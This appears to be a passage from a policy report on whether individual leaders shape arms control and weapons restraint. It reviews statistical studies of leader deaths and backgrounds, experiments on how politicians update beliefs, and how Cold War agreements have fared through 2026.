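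Only some kinds of restraint required a willing partner. Kennedy and Khrushchev needed each other, and McNamara's proposal made no progress until Moscow was interested. Nixon and de Klerk acted alone because each had concluded that his country would be no less safe without the weapons, even if no other country followed. Their decisions are the most complete acts of disarmament in the table and show the least evidence of a conversion. Restraint of this kind may depend less on a leader's fear of a weapon than on how little the country expects to lose by giving it up.

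These conditions depend partly on what leaders believe. Kennedy had to work for the treaty's 80 Senate votes. He set up a citizens' committee to campaign for it, asked Cousins to plan the committee's work and accepted the Joint Chiefs' terms to keep them from opposing the treaty. A president who cared less might have given up when the inspections dispute began, as Kennedy's advisers in the State Department might have preferred. His conviction probably mattered most in assembling this support, but to get it he had to accept a treaty that let the development of new weapons continue.

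## Statistical studies of how much individual leaders matter

In case histories of famous leaders, the circumstances that brought a leader to power may also explain what happened next. Statistical studies cover hundreds of leaders but have the same problem. Voters remove governments during recessions and officers stage coups during crises, so a country's fortunes often change along with its leader even if the leader made no difference. To isolate a leader's effect, researchers need changes of leader that had nothing to do with the state of the country.

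### Deaths in office

Natural and accidental deaths come close to meeting this condition. The date of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes more than usual afterward, the change of leader is the likely cause. Researchers call this a natural experiment because chance takes the place of the random assignment used in a laboratory. It also resembles the replacement test, except that the alternative leader is a real successor instead of an imagined one.

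In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Jones and Olken collected data on the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these leaders, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and 57 of the deaths had usable economic growth figures for the years before and after. For each of these 57 deaths, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, excluding the year of the death. They looked for unusually large changes in either direction, because a death can remove a good leader or a bad one. The average change was almost exactly zero, but the individual changes varied more than would be expected if leaders were interchangeable.

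The size of a leader's effect follows from this extra variation. Let J be the variance of the changes around deaths, divided by the variance that chance alone would produce. Let σ be the normal year-to-year variation in growth, measured as a standard deviation, and T the number of years on each side of the death. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by

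θ = σ √((J − 1) / T)

With J = 1.312, σ = 6 percentage points and T = 5, the effect is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is very large for a national economy. The evidence that the effect exists is less impressive. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 6 per cent of the time on one statistical test and about 2 per cent on another. Two checks support the method. Economic growth did not predict when leaders died, and it did not change unusually around imaginary deaths that Jones and Olken placed five or six years before the real ones.

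The effect came from autocracies, where the deaths of 29 leaders implied an effect of 2.1 percentage points. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken's explanation is that democratic institutions constrain leaders. But the test will also detect no effect if a successor closely resembles the dead leader, as a deputy from the same party often does, even when both had great power.

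Among autocracies, the effect was strong after nine deaths in countries without political parties but undetectable after fifteen deaths in countries with them. The Soviet Union would belong to the second group, since its general secretary led a ruling party and answered to the Politburo. These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion about Gorbachev. The list of deaths includes no Soviet leader, although three died in office in the 1980s.

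### Assassinations that succeeded and failed

People try to kill leaders more often in wartime and in autocracies, so assassinations are not random. But once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and killed bystanders instead. Jones and Olken used this luck in *Hit or Miss?* (2007; journal version 2009) to compare countries whose leaders died with countries whose leaders survived. They found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died.

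A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move from autocracy to democracy within about a year if an assassination attempt killed its autocrat than if he survived. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow lawful procedures. The difference in democracy remained ten years after the attempt but had largely faded after twenty. The death of a democratic leader in an attempt made no difference to the country's institutions.

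These figures measure the gap between what follows successful and failed assassination attempts. Part of that gap could come from autocrats who survive and then crack down on their opponents. Jones and Olken estimated that the leaders' deaths accounted for most of the gap, though they considered this estimate more speculative.

The results for war are weaker. A leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. Small conflicts already under way were more likely to intensify after a leader died, and there was some evidence that large wars ended sooner. In their earlier study of natural deaths, Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict, but they warned that their sample might have missed a real effect because wars are so rare.

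### A retest with a different method

A sudden death may disrupt a government, and the disruption could alter growth even if every leader were equally able. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, raised this objection and tested leaders' effects without relying on deaths. They measured how closely growth in each country followed the terms of its leaders. Then they shuffled the order of the leaders at random 1,000 times, keeping the length of each term, and measured the fit each time. If leaders make no difference, the real order should fit no better than a typical shuffled one.

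Only three of the 1,000 shuffles fitted as well as the real order. The results again implied that a leader one standard deviation above the mean raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Berry and Fowler found leader effects in countries that had moved between autocracy and democracy, somewhat weaker evidence in permanent autocracies, and none in permanent democracies. A weakness of their method is that growth can affect how long a leader stays in office, but this rarely produced false results in simulations.

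Berry and Fowler also applied the method to the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies. Of nine financial outcomes, including investment and return on assets, only cash holdings varied with the chief executive to a statistically significant degree. They point out that companies may simply hire people of similar ability, in which case a bad appointment could still do great harm. The nine outcomes are also weak evidence about whether the head of an AI company could delay a new model.

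In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Few had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero, and autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among them. This casts some doubt on the claim that leaders matter more in autocracies. And a finding that leaders matter on average does not show that Reagan or Gorbachev was decisive.

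### Leaders' backgrounds and decisions about weapons

Other researchers study what leaders did before taking office. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis compiled data on the backgrounds of more than 2,500 leaders, including military service, combat and participation in rebellions. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) used these data and found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes than leaders who had fought. Former rebels were also especially likely to start disputes. One interpretation is that combat teaches people the harm that force does, but leaders did not enter combat at random. A country with dangerous neighbours may give its future leaders more military experience and also more occasions to fight once in office.

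In *When Leaders Matter* (2013; journal version 2015), Fuhrmann and Horowitz asked whether former rebels are also more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They argued that people who have risked their lives to overthrow a government value independence highly, distrust allies' promises of protection and tolerate risk. Their sample covered 1,322 leaders from 1945 to 2000, of whom 41, in 16 countries, pursued nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz coded 29 of the 41 as former rebels.

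After adjusting for factors such as civil war, type of government and alliances, Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimated that rebel experience raised a leader's probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year by 542 per cent, from 4 per cent to 25 per cent. This estimate applies to conditions in which a nuclear programme is unusually likely in their model. The unadjusted difference is smaller. During the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing nuclear weapons in about 8 per cent of their years in office, against 2 per cent for other leaders.

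The main weakness is selection, since countries that have suffered occupation or civil war may be more likely to have both rebel leaders and a strong demand for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz addressed this by comparing leaders within the same country, and the link between rebel leaders and the pursuit of nuclear weapons remained. But that comparison excluded countries that never pursued the bomb, which removed 91 per cent of their observations.

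There are also fewer independent decisions than leaders. France and Yugoslavia account for 14 of the 41 leaders, many of whom inherited a programme that someone else had started. The results were similar when both countries were left out, and again when only the start of a programme was counted. Those checks make the relationship more credible, but they reduce an already small number of cases.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, tried to measure beliefs more directly. In his 2006 book *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, he used leaders' speeches to classify how they saw their own nation in relation to others. *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) describes the two dimensions he used. A leader is "sportsmanlike" if he regards other nations as fellow competitors and "oppositional" if he regards them as enemies. He is also "nationalist" if he thinks his nation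 can hold its own, or "subaltern" if he thinks it ranks below others. Hymans argued that oppositional nationalists, who combine fear with pride, are the most committed to acquiring nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz note that Hymans studied only Argentina, Australia, France and India. Speeches are also signals in Jervis's sense, because leaders write them for an audience. Even if a speech reveals a leader's sincere self-image, it is unclear whether the leader would have held that self-image in a safer country. Matsuura and colleagues make this last criticism of studies of leaders' beliefs in general.

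Matsuura and colleagues studied leaders' education and found that those who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Leaders who had studied in Western countries with nuclear arsenals were less likely to pursue chemical and biological weapons but more likely to pursue nuclear ones. The researchers argue that these students came to see nuclear weapons as prestigious and militarily useful, while absorbing a strong taboo against the other two kinds. A difference in general ability or ambition would not easily explain this contrast. But students and their families choose where to study, and the researchers used where the students went to infer what they had learned.

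### Replacing a leader and persuading one

None of these researchers measured what happens when a sitting leader changes their mind. The studies of deaths look at changes of leader, and the studies of backgrounds look at experiences leaders had before taking office. Both suggest that a government's policy can depend on who leads it. This must be true if changing a few leaders' minds can bring restraint, but it falls well short of proving that it can.

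Replacing a leader changes much more than beliefs. Suppose an autocrat who built a weapons programme dies and his successor cancels it. The successor may think differently about the weapons, but he may also have other advisers and owe his position to other people, and he has not staked his reputation on the programme. If the old autocrat had instead been persuaded to cancel it, he would still have had to face the generals he had promoted for building it. The growth studies are even less relevant to persuasion, because a new leader may improve a country's economy just by being more competent.

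A persuaded leader can also have advantages that a successor lacks, such as Reagan's anti-communist record. Persuading a leader could therefore have a smaller or larger effect than replacing one.

The studies of leaders' backgrounds give some reason to doubt that persuasion is easy. If fighting in a rebellion at 25 still influences a leader's decisions at 60, the attitudes it produced must be durable. Leaders' beliefs could then matter a great deal and still be hard to change. These studies don't measure how often an argument or new information changes a politician's mind, but other researchers have studied that with experiments.

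Gorbachev's case combines the two processes, since he replaced Chernenko and then changed his mind about parity. Statistical work on autocracies makes it more plausible that the choice of general secretary mattered, but it cannot separate that choice's effect on later policy from the effect of what Gorbachev learned in office. The Politburo notes and Chernyaev's diary remain better evidence on that point.

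### From growth and nuclear programmes to treaties

Every country has a growth rate every year, whereas treaties are rare. A government can also affect growth without anyone else's consent, but other people can block a treaty, so an individual could have a large influence on economic policy and little on arms control. The reverse is also possible, since presidents usually have more freedom in foreign policy than in economic policy.

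The decision to seek nuclear weapons is closer to this report's subject, and it most resembles restraint that a government can exercise alone, as Nixon did with biological weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz mention three cases of such restraint, in which the first leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, none of them a former rebel, gave up the nuclear weapons their countries had inherited from the Soviet Union. But their main analysis drops each country once it has built a bomb, because its leader can no longer be seeking a first one. It therefore excludes every American and Soviet leader who signed a nuclear arms control treaty with the other side.

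A similar statistical study of those treaties would have very few cases. From the test ban of 1963 to START in 1991, only twelve men led the United States or the Soviet Union. Their terms overlapped, so each treaty reflects two leaders, and the balance of forces and both economies changed along with them. Studies of whether new leaders break their predecessors' commitments have more cases, but they concern how long agreements last, not why leaders sign them.

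## Experiments on whether politicians change their minds

Experiments can test persuasion directly, which the studies of leaders' deaths and backgrounds could not. Researchers give information to some randomly chosen officials and not to others. Because the choice is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the information rather than to the officials' backgrounds.

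### Brazilian mayors and research findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors, conducted through the national confederation of municipalities. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy.

In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result of a real evaluation from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average they offered tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result typically moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, although roughly a quarter of participants did not change theirs at all. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that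 officials discounted results they had not expected. Officials whose opinion of the programme improved also offered more for practical advice on running one.

The second experiment tested whether new information changed policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite 937 others. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the mayors and their tax officials. About 32 per cent of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited used reminders, and the researchers estimated that attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use them.

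The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 20 points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the estimate is based on a gap of about four points between all invited mayors and all uninvited ones. More than a year later, the mayors who attended and their tax officials had more accurate beliefs about the letters. But some mayors may have adopted the letters because the session reminded them that the policy existed, or because experts seemed to recommend it.

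Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. A mayor who liked the idea had little opposition to overcome. Acting on a change of mind was much harder for Gorbachev, who had to override his military leadership to give up the Oka missile.

### Danish councillors and unwelcome figures

Danish researchers ran an experiment on a subject that already divided politicians, whether public or private organisations should provide public services. In November 2014 they wrote to all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 took part. The councillors first said which kind of provider they preferred. They then saw invented numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools, and had to say which school performed better. Converted to percentages, the numbers showed that 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with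 one school and 75 per cent with the other.

Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, and about three quarters of them answered correctly, whatever their politics. Others saw the same figures with one school labelled public and the other private. The researchers ran a parallel test with road maintenance. Across the two tests, 84 to 98 per cent of councillors answered correctly when the figures strongly favoured their own side, but only 38 to 61 per cent did when the figures went most strongly against their views. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting information to reach a conclusion one already prefers.

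More evidence did not narrow the gap in accuracy between councillors who liked a result and those who disliked it. In a third test, councillors compared public and private rehabilitation centres using results for one, three or five kinds of injury. When the private centre did better, the gap between its natural supporters and its opponents grew from 28 points with one set of results to 50 points with five. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public centre did better, but that increase was not statistically significant. Most of the growth came because councillors who liked the result became more accurate, while those who disliked it improved little or not at all.

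The councillors read made-up numbers with nothing at stake, and the researchers measured whether they interpreted them correctly, not whether they changed their minds about privatisation. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, expect evidence to influence politicians eventually, because few can deny clear facts for years and stay credible with voters. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens made errors of a similar size, but politicians may be harder to correct. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that they resist attempts to reduce this bias more than the public does.

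The Brazilian and Danish results are compatible if officials learn readily until a question becomes part of a political identity. In that case, evidence about the dangers of AI would influence leaders more before their parties have taken sides.

Politicians can also accept a fact without adopting a new policy. Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* describes a study in which the political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially. Correcting the mistake did not really change their opinions. Similarly, a head of government could accept a higher estimate of some danger without giving that danger higher priority.

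### Good news, bad news and trusted messengers

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared officials' answers with those that Bayesian updating would produce. The rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

where k = V / (V + S). V is the variance of the person's old estimate, a measure of how unsure they were, and S is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points and a study finds 5. If the official's estimate and the study are equally uncertain, k is one half and the new estimate should be 4. If the study is much less precise than that, the official should hardly move.

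The 400 participants came mainly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff or researchers. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw hypothetical study results that were better or worse than they had expected, and then revised the probabilities.

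Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Together, these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would. They also became too confident, with a range of uncertainty 31 per cent too narrow. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers and researchers, but the policymakers began with higher expectations and more certainty despite knowing less about the programmes.

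The bias towards good news is not well established, since the Brazilian officials did not show it. It is also unclear how the bias would affect responses to warnings. A report that the adversary is more dangerous than expected is bad news, but it supports the policy of a president who already wants a larger arsenal.

Officials also care about who gives the advice. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between programmes that differed in their estimated effects and in who recommended them. The policymakers would accept a programme whose effect on enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. Most such programmes have a total effect smaller than that. This fits the histories of Gorbachev and Nixon, whose scientific advice came through people they had chosen or already trusted.

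### Whether officials respond like the public

Senior officials are extremely difficult to recruit, as Hafner-Burton points out in *Elite Decision-Making and International Law*, so experiments on them are rare. Experiments on the public are much easier to run and would be a useful substitute if officials responded the same way.

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both elites and the public, to test whether the two groups respond differently. His "elites" included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that Kertzer compared 162 treatment effects from 26 studies. Elites and the public differed significantly in 39 of them. After he corrected for differences that would appear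 by chance across so many comparisons, 19 remained, or about 12 per cent of the 162. He also found that the two groups held similar opinions on foreign policy once he had adjusted for demographic differences between them.

Guntermann and Lenz reanalysed the experiments. They removed comparisons that did not test a real political treatment and combined those that were nearly the same, which left 90. Elites and the public responded significantly differently in 21 of these, or 23 per cent. They also found that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. If a message affects neither officials nor voters, the two groups have responded alike only in the sense that both ignored it. Just 30 treatments clearly affected the elites, and in 19 of those, or 63 per cent, the effect on the public was significantly different.

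That last figure probably exaggerates the gap. Elite samples are often small, so some of the 30 effects will look large partly by luck, and selecting them for their size also inflates the difference from the public. Even so, Kertzer's result supports using the public as a substitute less strongly than his 12 per cent suggests. When nobody has tested officials themselves, experiments on voters provide little more than a reasonable first guess about them.

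### The audience of *The Day After*

In 1983 Reagan and much of the American public saw the frightening film *The Day After*. About 100 million people watched it on 20 November, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, credits the film and its aftermath with making the world safer, at least temporarily, than it had been for decades.

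*Before and after The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports on random national telephone surveys conducted before and after the film's evening broadcast. The researchers found that the film did not transform viewers' opinions about armaments or nuclear war. They also examined communications to the White House, Congress, the ABC network, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups for changes in behaviour, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was that the public rallied round Reagan, although many had expected the film to turn opinion against the arms race.

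In his diary, Reagan took the film as a reason to keep a deterrent, which is closer to this response than to a change of mind. Both reactions fit the Danish finding that people interpret new material in line with what they already think. The surveys are therefore a reason to doubt that the film alone changed Reagan's policy.

The surveys do not rule out that the film changed Reagan's mind, because they measure averages. The researchers could not have detected a deep change in one viewer in a thousand, but one viewer is enough if that viewer is the president. Unlike most viewers, Reagan also had some control over the danger, and Cohen's account of fear suggests that such control makes a frightened person more cautious. Finally, Reagan's concern seems to have grown over months, which surveys on the night of the broadcast could not detect.

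### Willingness to sign an agreement

In *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015) studied a decision closer to arms control. Their 95 American participants averaged 22 years' experience and included former members of Congress, senior trade and Treasury officials, and people from business and advocacy groups. All read about a proposed trade agreement with the structure of an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the others do, but not otherwise. Arms control can have the same structure when each government would rather show restraint than race, provided its rivals do too.

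Half the descriptions, chosen at random, included an independent body that would punish violations, and the other half said there was no formal punishment. Participants said how likely they were to sign. The researchers then told all of them that there was a 50 per cent chance that their own country would fail to comply, and asked again. The share who put their chance of signing above 60 per cent fell from 64 to 37 per cent, and the average stated likelihood fell by about 15 percentage points.

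The fall was almost the same with and without formal punishment. It was larger among participants who, in a separate task, were more willing to wait for a bigger cash prize. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think these patient participants worried more about their country's reputation or about later retaliation, but could not tell which. The researchers also reminded every participant that breaking the agreement could damage the country's credibility, so some may have lowered their answers because that seemed honourable.

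Other terms of an agreement can make officials more willing to join. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, a study of 92 American policy elites and 509 students, adding enforcement made participants more willing to ratify a treaty. Their skill at anticipating other people's moves had twice as large an effect. Officials may therefore accept or refuse the same kind of restraint depending on its terms and on whether they expect their country to comply, even if they think the alternative is as dangerous as before.

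Politicians' expectations about compliance depend partly on what they think voters will support, and they are often wrong about that. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the American public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A president who makes this mistake may give up on an agreement that voters would have accepted.

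### How far the results reach

None of the participants was a head of government, and none was deciding about weapons or AI. The Danish councillors and the development officials answered technical questions in a single sitting, and their answers did not affect real policy. Only the Brazilian experiment on tax letters followed officials long enough to observe a lasting change.

The experiments could overstate or understate what persuading a national leader can achieve. A short presentation is much weaker than the months of conversations Gorbachev had with his advisers and foreign visitors, or the hours Norman Cousins spent with Khrushchev. Leaders who receive that much attention may change their minds more than a mayor does after 45 minutes, though they will usually find it harder to act on the change.

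## How long the agreements outlasted the leaders who made them

A leader who changes his mind eventually leaves office, and his successor may not share the fear or trust that led to an agreement. Whether the restraint continues then depends on entrenchment, meaning whatever makes a decision hard to undo, such as law, the destruction of equipment or a coalition that supports the decision. Reagan left the presidency in January 1989 and Gorbachev resigned in December 1991. Their successors have kept some of the Cold War agreements, withdrawn from two of the most important and let the last treaty limiting strategic weapons expire.

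### Warhead numbers since 1986

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in the Federation of American Scientists' continually updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the world's nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, the year of the Reykjavik summit. By the start of 2026 the total had fallen 83 per cent, to about 12,187. Most of the decline happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit current or recent treaties for it. That timing fits the collapse of the Soviet Union as well as it fits the agreements of Reagan, Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush, so the totals cannot show how much the agreements contributed.

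The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling slowly because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number available to armed forces fell to 9,272 in 2017 but had risen to 9,745 by the start of 2026, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China now has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the total will soon start to rise too, as dismantling slows and new deployments speed up.

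### The pause of 1989

The first successor was Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president. He belonged to the same party and relied on much the same voters, yet he suspended the strategic arms talks and ordered a review of policy towards Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance and said publicly that the Cold War was not over. The talks did not resume until June 1989.

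The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed in 1987, stayed in force. The Senate had approved it by 93 votes to 5, and both countries went on destroying missiles. But Bush dropped Reagan's goal of abolishing all nuclear weapons, which no law required him to pursue. He signed START in July 1991, so the pause only delayed arms control. The delay still carried some risk, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing and START did not take effect until December 1994.

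### Two treaties that later presidents left

Nixon and Brezhnev's ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences, lasted thirty years. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, arguing that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972, but Bush did not ask it to vote on leaving. The treaty ended in June 2002, and the next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

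Russia wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, so the United States alone decided to withdraw, and the decision was largely George W. Bush's. The replacement test suggests that he mattered. Bill Clinton had tried to amend the treaty and postponed a decision on deploying national missile defences. Al Gore, his vice president, would probably have continued on that course if he had won in 2000.

Both parties had lost interest in the INF Treaty by the time it ended. Its inspections stopped on schedule in 2001. Vladimir Putin complained in 2007 that countries near Russia were building missiles that Russia could not have, and in 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also worried about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many such missiles. Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the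 treaty ended that August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had prohibited.

In 2025, Russia abandoned its promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles before the United States did. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* warns that these missiles give leaders less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Russia has since fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads, and SIPRI reports that Russia is building a base for the missile in Belarus.

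### Tactical weapons and South Africa's bombs

In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces around the world and from surface ships. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made his government fear that the Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, renewed and extended them. The governments never wrote these pledges into a treaty or arranged inspections.

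The American withdrawals have largely lasted. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only 100 to 120 short-range American bombs remain in Europe, which once held thousands. They estimate that Russia has 1,794 non-strategic warheads, and Russia says all of its non-strategic warheads are in central storage. In 2020 the American government predicted a large increase in Russia's total, but that has not happened.

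Russia and Belarus also say that Russian nuclear weapons are now in Belarus, which would reverse one effect of the 1991 withdrawals. SIPRI treats this only as a claim, but a report summarised in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) presents it as fact. Without inspections, outsiders have few ways to check.

South Africa's disarmament remains complete. After de Klerk disclosed the programme, international inspectors checked its records and facilities. The African National Congress, which had opposed the bomb, took power in 1994 and had no reason to rebuild it. But the government kept the enriched uranium from the weapons, under inspection, so a future president who wanted the bomb would not have to start from nothing.

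### The Soviet Union and the biological weapons convention

After Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stocks and converted part of Fort Detrick, the centre of the programme, to cancer research. In 1972 the American, British and Soviet governments opened for signature a convention that banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and it took effect in 1975. The convention had no inspections, and a government that suspected another of cheating could only complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

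The Soviet Union expanded its own programme at the same time. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people between them. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme. His account may be biased because he was explaining his own conduct, but the scale of the Soviet programme is beyond doubt.

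In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had argued for Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, at first found this explanation plausible. He led a team to the city in 1992, and they established that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

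The programme continued under Gorbachev. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme in detail. The British and American governments then pressed Gorbachev about it in private. He was open about missiles but did not admit to this programme. Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the American government still accuses it of having an offensive programme.

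The United States kept to its renunciation of biological weapons for two decades while the Soviet Union cheated. The American decision was sincere, but it did not bind the Soviet government. American restraint survived because it did not depend on Soviet behaviour. The United States still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, so officials who learned about Biopreparat had a reason to demand inspections in Russia but not to start producing anthrax again. A government that thought it needed biological weapons would have had a strong incentive to resume production.

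### Strategic limits and nuclear testing in late 2026

New START, which Barack Obama and Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Joe Biden and Putin extended it for five years in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, a year after he invaded Ukraine.

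In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this "a good idea" (Kimball, 2025, *A Model for Effective Nuclear Risk Reduction*), but no agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

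When those six months ended, the two governments were not talking. The United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A source told the newspaper that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In September Putin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret that Russia's offer to preserve the limits had not been carried out, according to Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

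Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the statement from Geneva that a nuclear war cannot be won. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the statement as a recycled vow. The words themselves commit a leader to very little. After Reagan and Gorbachev said them, it took two years of negotiation to reach a treaty.

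Restraint on testing has lasted better. Kennedy was killed three months after his secretary of state signed the 1963 test ban treaty, and Khrushchev lost power the following year, but the treaty is still in force. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which had not signed, continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

Underground tests remain lawful for the main nuclear powers because the comprehensive ban that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1996 has never taken effect. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but the treaty cannot take effect until several particular countries have all ratified it, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. For now, the only restraints on underground tests are the voluntary moratoriums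 that the largest nuclear powers have observed since the 1990s.

In October 2025 Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order could have meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and that later statements by his senior officials did not clarify which. Putin replied that Russia would respond if the United States or another party carried out a nuclear explosion.

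The moratoriums were still holding in late September 2026, when Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to them (Zakharova, 2026, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*). Verification has also become a source of dispute. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that was meant to help detect nuclear tests in underground cavities, which muffle the shock. Some accuse China of conducting such tests in secret.

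### How restraint becomes hard to undo

Six mechanisms help explain these different outcomes. The entries in the table are judgements, and "partner" means a rival that is content to keep the agreement.

| Restraint | Ratified law | Physical destruction | Inspection | New bureaucracy | Supporting coalition | Satisfied partner | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
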